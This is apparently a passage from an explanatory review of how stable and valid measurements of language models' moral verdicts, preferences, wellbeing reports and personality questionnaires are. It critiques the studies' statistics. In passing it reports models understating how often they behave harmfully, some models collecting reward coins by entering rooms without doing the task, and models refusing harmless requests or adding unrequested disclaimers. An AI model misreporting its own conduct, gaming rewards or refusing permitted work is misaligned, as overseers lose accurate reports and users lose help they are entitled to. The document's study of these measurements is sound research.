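The same paper shows that a model can become less sensitive to the order of the options without becoming less swayed by the narrator. Reversing the order flipped 14.3 percent of the base model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas. After training in which the model rewarded its own moral arguments, this fell to 6.6 percent, but the model still sided with both narrators 44.0 percent of the time. Four carefully chosen examples in the prompt worked better than the training, reducing flipped verdicts to 2.1 percent and siding with both narrators to 26.8 percent.

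### Changing the instructions

For the last three rows of the table, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions and left the posts as they were. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system prompt, or sent the post with no instructions. They conclude that such choices matter more than anything else they varied.

The rows are not directly comparable, however. The instruction tests used only 100 original posts per model, drawn equally from four kinds of verdict. Verdicts that blame the other person are the most stable kind, and they make up 55.6 percent of the full set but only about a quarter of the smaller sample. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of dilemmas whose verdicts change easily, so its noise floor must be higher than 8.3 percent, though the paper doesn't report it. GPT-4.1's 39 percent for the system prompt is probably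 too large for the sample to explain. But the researchers also changed the wording of the instructions slightly when they moved them, so the position may not be the only cause.

Across the three versions that asked for a verdict, 59 to 68 percent of verdicts matched, depending on the model. The paper's abstract reports only 35.7 percent agreement across "all three protocols". That figure fits the detailed results only if it includes free-form advice.

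Free-form advice produced the highest flip rate, 55 percent, but labelling error accounts for part of it. The models wrote ordinary advice, and GPT-4.1-mini sorted each reply into one of the five verdicts. Two people who labelled a sample of the replies agreed on 66 percent of them (a kappa of 0.57). GPT-4.1-mini matched one of them on 48 percent and the other on 56 percent. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies, so the error rate over all replies should be lower, but it is still large enough to produce many false flips.

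Labellers agreed much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, with a kappa of 0.76. The free-form replies still differ on this simpler measure. Of the 875 replies that switched between blaming and clearing the narrator, 775 switched to clearing. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 percent to 9.2 percent.

This doesn't have to mean that the models' judgments changed. Nobody had asked them for a verdict, and a person who thinks a friend behaved badly may still offer only sympathy and practical suggestions. But most people who bring a quarrel to a chatbot don't give it five labels to choose from, so a study that forces a verdict may be a poor guide to the advice they get.

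### Which verdicts hold up

Verdicts that blamed only one person were the most stable. Under the content edits, verdicts against the other person flipped 8.9 percent of the time and verdicts against the narrator flipped 29.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for verdicts blaming everyone and 54.0 percent for verdicts blaming no one.

The order of the categories is more trustworthy than the size of their flip rates. The most stable category contains 55.6 percent of verdicts, so these rates imply that at least 18 percent of all verdicts flipped, but the paper reports an overall rate of 12.4 percent. For verdicts that blame no one, it also gives a rate of 30.2 percent in another passage.

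Rerunning a prompt gives some warning of which verdicts are fragile. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts on each of 200 dilemmas and calculated

normalised entropy = −(Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln 5

where *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. The result is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. One dissenting run in 15 gives 0.15, which is close to DeepSeek's average of 0.157. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.043. A dilemma with an entropy of 0.05 had a predicted flip rate of 15 to 25 percent, and one with 0.4 had a predicted rate of 35 to 55 percent.

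Entropy is only a weak warning that a verdict may flip. Its correlation with flipping ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures are safer because they come from an analysis that used separate runs for the entropy and the reference verdict.

Reasoning before answering did little to make verdicts more consistent. Four reasoning models still flipped 19.4 percent of their verdicts on the smaller sample. The fairest comparisons are between versions of the same underlying model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave matching verdicts under all three sets of instructions 69.2 percent of the time with its reasoning mode on and 67.8 percent with it off. DeepSeek's reasoning version reached 61.3 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for the version without reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.1, at 78.4 percent against 58.9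 percent, but they are different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

### Moral judgments in late 2026

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and reached a more favourable conclusion. It collected 1.1 million replies in six languages to questions about up to 105 short stories, some describing innocent acts and others clear wrongs. It varied the form of the question ("Was what Finn did wrong?", "wrong or right?", "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?") and the form of the answer, from a free sentence to a single letter.

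They also asked about opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right", and separated the judgment from the habit of answering. Let *q*₁ be the share of replies that call the act wrong when the question asks whether it was wrong, and *q*₂ the share that call it wrong when the question asks whether it was right. Then

judgment = (*q*₁ + *q*₂) / 2

wording bias = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) / 2

If the shares are 0.7 and 0.9, the judgment is 0.8 and the bias is −0.1, toward "no". With ordinary yes-or-no questions, every model was biased toward "no" in every language, with an average bias of −0.11.

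Once Huang and colleagues had balanced the opposite terms, a model's judgments of the stories had a median correlation of at least 0.90, across models and languages, for almost every pair of question and answer forms. The exception was the word "yes" or "no" after a negative question, because someone who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either word. The opening word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3.3 percent of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3 percent of replies to negative ones. The full sentences still correlated at 0.94 with the judgments that models gave in free sentences. A researcher who scored only the first word would therefore report unstable moral judgments when the model's stated judgment had hardly changed.

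The high correlations partly reflect the choice of stories, since any competent respondent will rate a cruel act worse than an innocent one. When Huang and colleagues removed the judgments that all the models shared, the median correlations for the same pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. They also left out replies that took no side, about 15 percent of the free sentences. They didn't retell the stories from another point of view, so their results don't show whether newer models would pass that test.

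### Choosing films in four wordings

Preferences have no agreed right answer, so it is harder to tell a good measure from a bad one. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models choose between pairs drawn from 200 films. They turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each film a strength *π* such that

probability of choosing film *i* over film *j* = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

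They tried four wordings on the four larger models. Three of them asked which film the model preferred, which it liked more, and which was closer to its taste. Within each model, the rankings from these wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 on average. Repeated runs of the "prefer" wording correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 across the eight models. Rewording therefore disturbed the rankings little more than rerunning did. (Runs differed even at temperature 0 because each one compared a different selection of pairs and shuffled their order.)

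The fourth wording was about which film the model would recommend to a general audience. The resulting ranking correlated with those from the other wordings at only about 0.26 to 0.31. Noise doesn't explain the drop, because if each ranking has a reliability of 0.88, correcting for noise raises a correlation of 0.28 only to 0.32. A respondent who understood the question should answer it differently, since a critic may love a slow Bengali drama and still recommend a comedy to strangers. The low correlation is a good sign because it shows that the models were not simply reproducing one list of famous films whatever the question.

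The conclusion about taste was also stable. All eight models favoured acclaimed but little-seen films over box-office hits that critics had ignored, choosing the acclaimed film in 66 to 88 percent of pairings. But the models had to pick a film every time, so the study can't show how often they would have said they had no preference.

### Stated preferences and behaviour

A preference that survives rewording may still be unrelated to what a model does. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested for this connection in three Claude models as part of a study of model welfare, *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, using three wordings 100 times each.

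Claude Opus 4's choice of topic depended on how the prompt was worded. When invited to discuss "any topic you like", it most often wrote about liminal spaces, such as tidal pools. When asked what it would "most like" to discuss, it chose consciousness and understanding. Consciousness was not among its ten most common themes under the first wording. Tagliabue and Dung point out that "like" and "most like" are different questions, since only the second requires a ranking.

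They then placed each model in a text-based environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room matched the topics the model had named. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. When free to choose, Opus 4 took 42 percent of its letters from the matching room and Claude Sonnet 4 took 55 percent, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 3.7 took 26 percent, so its stated interests barely predicted its choices.

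Tagliabue and Dung next added costs and rewards to the rooms. When the matching room cost ten times as much to enter as the criticism room, Opus 4's share fell to 36 percent and Sonnet 4's to 28 percent. When the criticism room instead paid ten times as much, the shares were 33 and 25 percent, and Sonnet 4 read more criticism than anything else. Sonnet 3.7 spent most of its time collecting coins.

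These trade-offs are hard to interpret because the coins could only be used to enter rooms, and the models earned or spent them on entering a room whether or not they read its letters. Some models repeatedly entered and left rooms to collect coins without reading anything. The free-choice result is easier to interpret, but it comes from only ten sessions per model and four very different rooms. A model that prefers philosophy to insults may not have a stable preference between philosophy and biology.

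In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten companies chose between tasks and then carried out the ones they chose. All twenty had similar preferences, including a strong aversion to tasks that involved an uncomfortable truth. Such choices may reliably distinguish between tasks but reveal little about how models differ from one another.

Models do worse at describing their own bad behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a description of a situation and estimated how they would act. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.22 when the models instead chose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour. They also understated how often they did harmful things. The Claude 4 models' stated interests matched their choices better, perhaps partly because naming a favourite topic doesn't carry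 the stigma of admitting to harm.

### Reports of wellbeing

The second half of Tagliabue and Dung's study had a less encouraging result. They adapted psychologist Carol Ryff's 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing and gave each item, in a fresh session, to the three Claude models and Hermes 3, an open model based on Llama. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. They then added material that should not affect a report of wellbeing. The table shows how far the average score moved over about 20 runs.

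| Added to the prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply inside a code block | +26.4 | +20.3 | +2.6 | +4.5 |
| End each sentence with a maths symbol | +16.5 | +1.9 | −15.6 | +12.7 |
| Put a flower emoji after every word | +21.4 | +4.7 | mostly refused | +22.2 |
| First rate a fictional conversation | +21.1 | +31.9 | +43.1 | +6.6 |
| Pretend to dislike cats | +17.8 | +27.7 | +25.7 | −6.0 |

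The three smallest changes were within the variation between reruns. All the others were statistically significant, and each model had at least three significant changes. The conversation was about two people's self-doubt, which might affect a person's answers too, and the instruction about cats gives the model a small role to play. But asking for a code block changes only the reply's format, and it still raised Opus 4's score by 0.6 of a step per item on a seven-step scale.

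Tagliabue and Dung found that the answers remained coherent within each condition, and they compare this to a radio that jumps between clear stations. Their test of coherence may be too weak to support that comparison. They counted a questionnaire as coherent if the answers within most of its six themes were close together, so a model that replied "neither agree nor disagree" to every item would pass perfectly. That model would score 168 on the questionnaire. Without the extra instructions, Hermes 3 averaged 161, Sonnet 4 averaged 170 and Opus 4 averaged 178. These models may have been choosing answers near the middle of the scale, and the extra instructions may have made their answers less noncommittal. The distribution of their answers to individual items would help to settle this.

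Framing can also shift newer models' self-reports. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) changed only the semantic framing of a situation and found that self-reports from Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each moved by about 1.5 points, compared with 0 and 0.3 points in a control condition. GPT-5.1 moved by about 0.4 points. The paper warns that a claim such as "our AI reports being content" deserves scepticism if framing alone can shift the report.

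*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) used generalizability theory to estimate how much prompt format affects models' stated preferences. It asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to their welfare, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations. Each outcome appeared five times in each of five prompt formats. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6 percent depended on the format.

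The models' rankings of the outcomes had a generalizability coefficient of 0.348 across the formats. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these figures imply a coefficient of only about 0.10 for a single format, and most reports of a model's preferences rely on a single format. The main analysis also excluded three models, including Claude, because too many of their answers could not be scored. These may have been the models most likely to question the premise.

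### Short answers and long ones

Most of these tests ask for a letter, a number or a short verdict, while many users receive several paragraphs. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short and long answers from five families of small open models. For short answers, models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Each action came with a list of values it served, and Nair and Wang used the choices to estimate how strongly a model favoured each of 301 values. For long answers, models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value ranked higher the earlier it first appeared.

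The rankings from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Training a model as an assistant modestly improved the match. Asking for 5 arguments instead of 10 or 20 also changed the ranking. Rankings were less stable on social and political issues than on everyday dilemmas.

Part of the mismatch may come from the method, because a value that appears in many arguments will tend to appear early by chance. If a model lists ten arguments in random order, a value found in five of them first appears at position 1.8 on average, and a value found in only one appears at position 5.5. Broad values such as honesty could therefore rank highly in long answers without the model preferring them. Noise also lowers the correlation, since even rankings from repeated long answers didn't match perfectly. The results give reason to doubt that short tests predict long answers, but they don't show that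 the models apply different values in the two formats.

### Arguing both sides

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, took the change of wording furthest by asking models to support opposite sides of one controversy. They drew about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on criticism and scandals. One prompt in a pair asks the model to explain why "you believe" that sweatshops do workers more harm than good, and the other asks why "you believe" that they are a necessary part of development. A second model scores the two replies from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement, and

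consistency = 25 × (average score + 2)

A model that always argues whichever side the prompt assigns should score near 0, and one that keeps to a single position should score near 100.

| Model | Consistency | Refused one side (%) | Refused both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 57.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
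| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 42.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that refusals cause much of the difference between models, because a model scores 100 for refusing both sides of a pair and 50 for refusing only one. Their figures don't support this for Claude. Without the pairs that contain a refusal, Haiku 3.5 scores about 71 and Sonnet 4 about 69, slightly higher than with those pairs included. However, Sonnet 4 often replied that it lacked the information to answer, which may count as consistent without revealing a value.

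The scoring model also uses less than the full scale. It gave an average of 82 to pairs of replies written to be fully consistent, while human raters gave them 99. It gave 8 to pairs written to conflict. Claude's scores are therefore closer to the practical maximum than to the middle of the scale.

A low score is harder to interpret. A prompt that begins "Explain why you believe" already contains an answer, and a model may treat it as a request for a persuasive essay. It could then argue both sides without changing its view, as a debating student does. GPT-5's score of 26 may therefore show mainly that it goes along with a user's premise. To find out whether it also lacks a stable view of sweatshops, a researcher would have to ask for its view in several wordings, without suggesting one, and compare the answers with the essays.

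## Personality questionnaires: stable scores that may not predict behaviour

Psychologists measure a personality trait by averaging a person's answers to many questions, so that the peculiarities of each question matter less. When researchers do the same with language models, they get some of the highest reliability figures in the field, but the scores are often only weakly related to how the models behave.

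### How a model takes a personality test

Most of these studies measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure. The prompt contains a statement about the model, such as "You love to daydream", and the model picks one of five answers from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Daydreaming counts towards openness, so "very accurate" scores 5 and "very inaccurate" scores 1. Researchers reverse the scoring for statements that count against the trait, such as "You do not like poetry". The score for each trait is the average over all its statements.

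Reversed statements protect this average against acquiescence. A model that answers "moderately accurate" to everything scores 4 on ordinary statements and 2 on reversed ones, so with equal numbers of each it averages a neutral 3. That 3 doesn't measure the model's personality, and checking the answers for internal consistency can reveal the problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave the models a standard Big Five questionnaire. For extraversion, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.93 on the ordinary statements alone but 0.17 with the reversed ones included.

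Researchers also have to decide whether the model sees its earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues tried both ways with 120 statements and seven older models. In fresh sessions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer under three different orders of the options for only 12 percent of the statements. When the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, the figure rose to 59 percent, but the model's personality profile also changed drastically. The added consistency came at least partly from the model following the pattern of its earlier answers, so it is weak evidence of a trait.

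### Why an average can be steadier than single answers

Answers to identical prompts correlated at only 0.55 in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, the May 2026 study of 50 models. That figure comes from just three items, all from anxiety questionnaires. Another 35 items appeared in two questionnaires with the same answer scale. When the researchers averaged each model's answers to all 35, the two averages correlated at 0.92 across models.

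To see how this can happen, suppose that every answer has a variance of 1. A share *c* comes from a tendency that affects all of a model's answers, 0.55 − *c* from its stable reaction to the particular item, and 0.45 from noise. For averages over *n* items,

correlation between repeated averages = (*c* + (0.55 − *c*) / *n*) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) / *n*)

Averaging shrinks the noise and the item-specific reactions but leaves the common tendency intact. If the items have nothing in common, *c* is 0 and the correlation stays at 0.55 however many items there are. But with 35 items, *c* only has to be 0.13 for the correlation to reach 0.92. So even weakly related items can produce a very repeatable average.

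We can't tell from the formula what the common tendency is. The study's full set of questionnaires included two versions of one about mental images and inner speech. These versions shared 33 items, so most of the 35 repeated items probably came from them. If so, the 0.92 shows that models differ reliably in how readily they claim to picture scenes or hear an inner voice, but we learn little from it about their personality in general.

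### How much the answers move

For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers from 25 open models. Their test, PERSIST, uses a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item one on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They put the questions in 250 random orders and tested 100 paraphrases of each. They also varied the model's persona, its reasoning and whether it could see the earlier conversation.

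Tosato and colleagues mainly measured the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, it was above 0.3 on a five-point scale. They warn that rare answers, two or three standard deviations from the mean, could appear as sudden changes in behaviour. But a model that answers 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3, and three such deviations are less than one point on the scale. Large models' answers therefore still vary, but not necessarily from one extreme to the other.

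Small variations can still add up. If the errors in ten answers were independent, averaging them would reduce a standard deviation of 0.3 to about 0.09. But within one conversation, an early answer may pull later ones in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove an error that the answers share. This may be why changing only the order of the questions could shift the trait scores considerably.

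Larger models gave less variable answers. They also described themselves in more extreme terms, as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, sometimes beyond the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that extreme answers could themselves reduce the variation, since the scores of a model that nearly always answers 5 cannot vary much.

Reasoning increased the variation. The variation rose with reasoning effort in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and it was higher with reasoning than without in Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models. Yet the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models generally gave their chosen answers higher probabilities when they reasoned more. Both results fit the earlier example of a model whose chains of reasoning confidently reach different answers.

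In PERSIST, paraphrasing had no significant effect beyond that of reordering in 19 smaller models, but it increased variation in the four largest. Four models are too few to show that this holds for large models in general. Conversation history made the smaller models less consistent and the four largest more consistent, whereas Sandhan and colleagues found that it made most of their models more consistent. The difference may arise because Sandhan and colleagues kept the questions in the same order, so a model saw a similar history on every run, while in PERSIST the history changed between runs.

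Tosato and colleagues tested whether models answer inconsistently because human questionnaires ask about things that don't apply to them. They rewrote the items, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but the answers varied about as much as before.

### Questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality

People's answers change with rewording too, so a fair test needs a human comparison. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They had GPT-5 rewrite every item, and two researchers corrected the rewrites. For example, "Every man ought to have a woman whom he adores" became "A man should have a special woman to love". They also analysed 144 Americans' answers to both versions.

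The models kept between 33 and 88 percent of their answers, depending on the model and the questionnaire. Jung and colleagues call this acceptable for most models because it was within the human range. Their standard is lenient, since a model failed only if its consistency was low enough to be an outlier among the human respondents. Llama 3.3 70B passed on the sexism questionnaire even though 59 percent of its answers changed, but this count includes changes of only one step on the six-point scale. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models were inconsistent across reworded personality items and that their scores varied more than people's on a retest.

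Reversing the answer options made some models less consistent. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 percent of its answers, while Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91 percent.

Jung and colleagues then checked whether the scores correlated with each other as psychological theory predicts. In people, sexism and racism tend to go together, and in the models they correlated at 0.47. Respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Concern for fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. All three correlations have the expected sign. But with 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so none of the three is significant on its own.

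The last test compared the scores with behaviour in three tasks:

- writing reference letters for men and women, scored by how often stereotyped words appeared
- recommending neighbourhoods to users who said they were white or Black, scored by how much better off the neighbourhoods for white users were
- advising people on moral dilemmas, scored by which values the advice supported

Questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. Some models that scored low on racism recommended much poorer neighbourhoods to Black users. Jung and colleagues conclude that the scores don't reflect what models do and can make a biased model look harmless.

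Two of the behavioural measures also have problems. In the neighbourhood task, the gap between white and Black users was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B. A small model may lack information about which neighbourhoods are prosperous, and without it the model can't steer users by race. A larger model has this information and can probably also identify the respectable answers to a racism questionnaire. Differences in capability could therefore produce a negative correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour.

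For the reference letters, the published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a letter about a woman would look more stereotyped than an otherwise identical letter about a man. These flaws make the size of the gap uncertain, but they aren't a reason to trust the questionnaires, because the scores still failed to predict the behaviour.

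### A questionnaire written for models

Questionnaires designed for humans might fail because they measure the wrong traits. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, in a fresh session each time. Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, to form five scales from 100 of the items.

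The scales' reliability is excellent by the usual standards. Alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97. Each model's average scores on runs 1 to 15 correlated with those on runs 16 to 30 at 0.965 or higher.

To compare these scores with behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 replies. The last column of the table corrects for measurement error in both the scores and the ratings.

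| Scale | Alpha | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, so the models did seem to differ on this trait. However, their self-descriptions didn't match those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average.

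Verbosity is a partial exception, but its correlation of 0.40 has a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). With only 25 models, each row of the table is uncertain. The average over the five scales, 0.09 with an upper limit of 0.18, is better evidence. Contreras acknowledges that twenty requests may have given the models too few occasions to show some of these traits.

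Three language models also rated the replies. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with these ratings and at 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only AI judges might have concluded that this scale was valid. The difference was only just significant, so the finding needs to be replicated.

### What produces such high coefficients

Much of the stability comes from averaging. Each half of the runs contained 15 answers to every item, and each scale had 10 to 29 items, so every score averaged 150 to 435 answers. Someone who gives a model the questionnaire only once should expect less stable scores. We can use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the correlation between two single runs of a whole scale. For deference, which had the lowest correlation between halves, it would fall from 0.965 to about 0.65. For verbosity, it would fall from 0.994 to about 0.92.

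Alpha is high partly because of how Contreras chose the items. Contreras started with 240 items and used factor analysis to keep the 100 that fitted one of the groups best. An alpha of 0.974 for the 26 deference items implies an average correlation of about 0.59 between them, which is unsurprising after such a selection. Alpha hardly changed when Contreras recalculated it from runs not used in the selection, but those runs came from the same 25 models, so they don't show that the items would correlate in other models.

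Every run also used the same wording, which raises retest reliability. Contreras didn't test paraphrases, but 60 of the original 300 items used another format, in which the model read a scenario and picked one of four replies. The scenario items and the agree-or-disagree items were meant to measure the same traits, but they failed as parallel forms because their rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

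A tendency unrelated to the intended trait can also raise reliability. In the 50-model study, a single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the differences between models across 45 questionnaires, on subjects from personality to anxiety and moral values. This dimension partly reflected how readily models claimed inner experiences and how far they gave socially approved answers. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human would, the variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61 percent, presumably because the models differed less about what people experience than about what to claim for themselves. People also rated the items on six properties, but these ratings explained only 22 percent of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the dimension.

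If a model denies having feelings every time, its answers about anxiety, empathy and loneliness will be stable and correlated. A questionnaire will then have a high alpha and a high retest correlation even if it measures only this habit of denial. Contreras similarly suggests that training may give a model a consistent way of describing itself without making its other replies match. The study didn't test this, but it would explain why the self-reports are so stable yet predict so little about behaviour.

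### The case for the questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) give the most developed defence in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. Validating a questionnaire requires many respondents, so they created respondents by adding short character descriptions to the prompt. Discover Magazine's *How to Measure The Personality of Your AI System* quotes one about an animal shelter worker whose favourite food is mushroom ravioli. According to Contreras's review, trait scores from the largest models trained to follow instructions correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established measures. Prompts that asked for more or less of a trait also changed the text the models wrote in the expected direction.

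Serapio-García and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025. It covers 18 models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) calls the framework the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots. In an announcement by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García said that the method lets researchers check how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. Evaluations should be tested this way, but few earlier studies did so.

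Jung and colleagues object that the results may depend on which character descriptions the researchers chose, and note that only 8 of the 18 models showed high reliability and validity in the 2023 version. Tosato and colleagues add that reliability was comparable to that of human tests only with particular prompts. Other researchers have found that the questionnaires don't work in models as they do in people. Contreras cites work by Dorner and colleagues in which three models' answers didn't fall into the usual five traits, even where alpha looked good.

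A more basic limitation is that the invented characters are the respondents in this design. Their consistency, like that of simulated survey respondents, is not evidence about the model itself.

The experiments with trait prompts have a similar limitation. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) extended them to tests of ability and safety, and found that personality prompts changed those results too. A trait described in a prompt therefore affects behaviour, but the prompt influences the questionnaire answers and the behaviour separately. A model told to be extremely talkative will agree that it is talkative and will also write more, even if its usual self-description is unrelated to how much it usually writes.

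These findings are therefore compatible with those of Contreras, who compared different models without assigned personalities. A company could reasonably use a questionnaire to check whether a new prompt makes its chatbot describe itself as more cautious. To find out whether the chatbot is more cautious than a competitor's, the company would have to give both chatbots real requests and compare the replies.

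## Whether one underlying degree of belief explains a model's answers

A score is more useful if it predicts something outside the test that produced it, and researchers can check whether this holds for scores of factual beliefs too. If a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, that belief should affect its answers to many questions about the patient. Researchers should then be able to predict some of those answers from the others.

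### One hidden number and sixteen prompts

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers can't observe but infer from several answers. Here it is a number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that a claim is true. Each answer is a noisy measurement of *z*. The prompts can be paraphrases or different tasks, such as stating a probability and deciding whether to take a bet, as long as every answer depends on *z*.

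Smolin and Wilder tested this idea on nine models in September 2026. They chose three kinds of yes-or-no fact:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies, is a werewolf
- whether people in one condition of a social science experiment gave higher answers on average than people in another

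They took 500 cases of each kind and gave each model 16 prompts about each case, at temperature 1. One prompt asked for a probability as a number, and two asked the model to choose a phrase such as "somewhat likely" or a range of probabilities. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under one of four stated rules, each worded in three ways.

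### Three versions of one rule

The first version gives a threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent. The second offers a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*,

expected gain = 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. In the third version, missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, not screening has an expected cost of 2*p* and screening has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Screening is cheaper when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which again means *p* above 1/3.

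A bet at *r* to 1 and a cost ratio of *r* both correspond to a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1). The other three rules had ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 percent. A model that puts the probability at 40 percent should say yes to all three versions of the 33.3 percent rule. If it refuses only the bet, it may be inconsistent, or it may be risk-averse, as many people are.

### Linking belief to choice

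The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). For each yes-or-no prompt, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit(probability of yes) = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*)

They estimate *α* and *β* separately for each prompt and require *β* to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −*α*/*β*, and this value of *z* is its decision threshold. The size of *β* determines how sharply its answers change around the threshold. For a threshold of 1/3, the formula gives these chances of a yes:

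| *β* | *z* = 0.2 | *z* = 0.33 | *z* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 50% | 99.6% |

Less capable models showed weak, noisy relationships, as in the top row, while more capable models came closer to the bottom row. For the prompt that asks for a number, the method assumes that the stated probabilities scatter around *z* itself, which fixes the scale.

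Smolin and Wilder kept a fifth of the cases for testing. For each of these, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the answers about likelihood from the decisions.

### How well the number predicts

They scored the predictions with a concordance index. For a yes-or-no prompt, this compares every case where the model said yes with every case where it said no, and gives the share of pairs in which the prediction was higher for the yes. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

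The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible relationship between belief and choice, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

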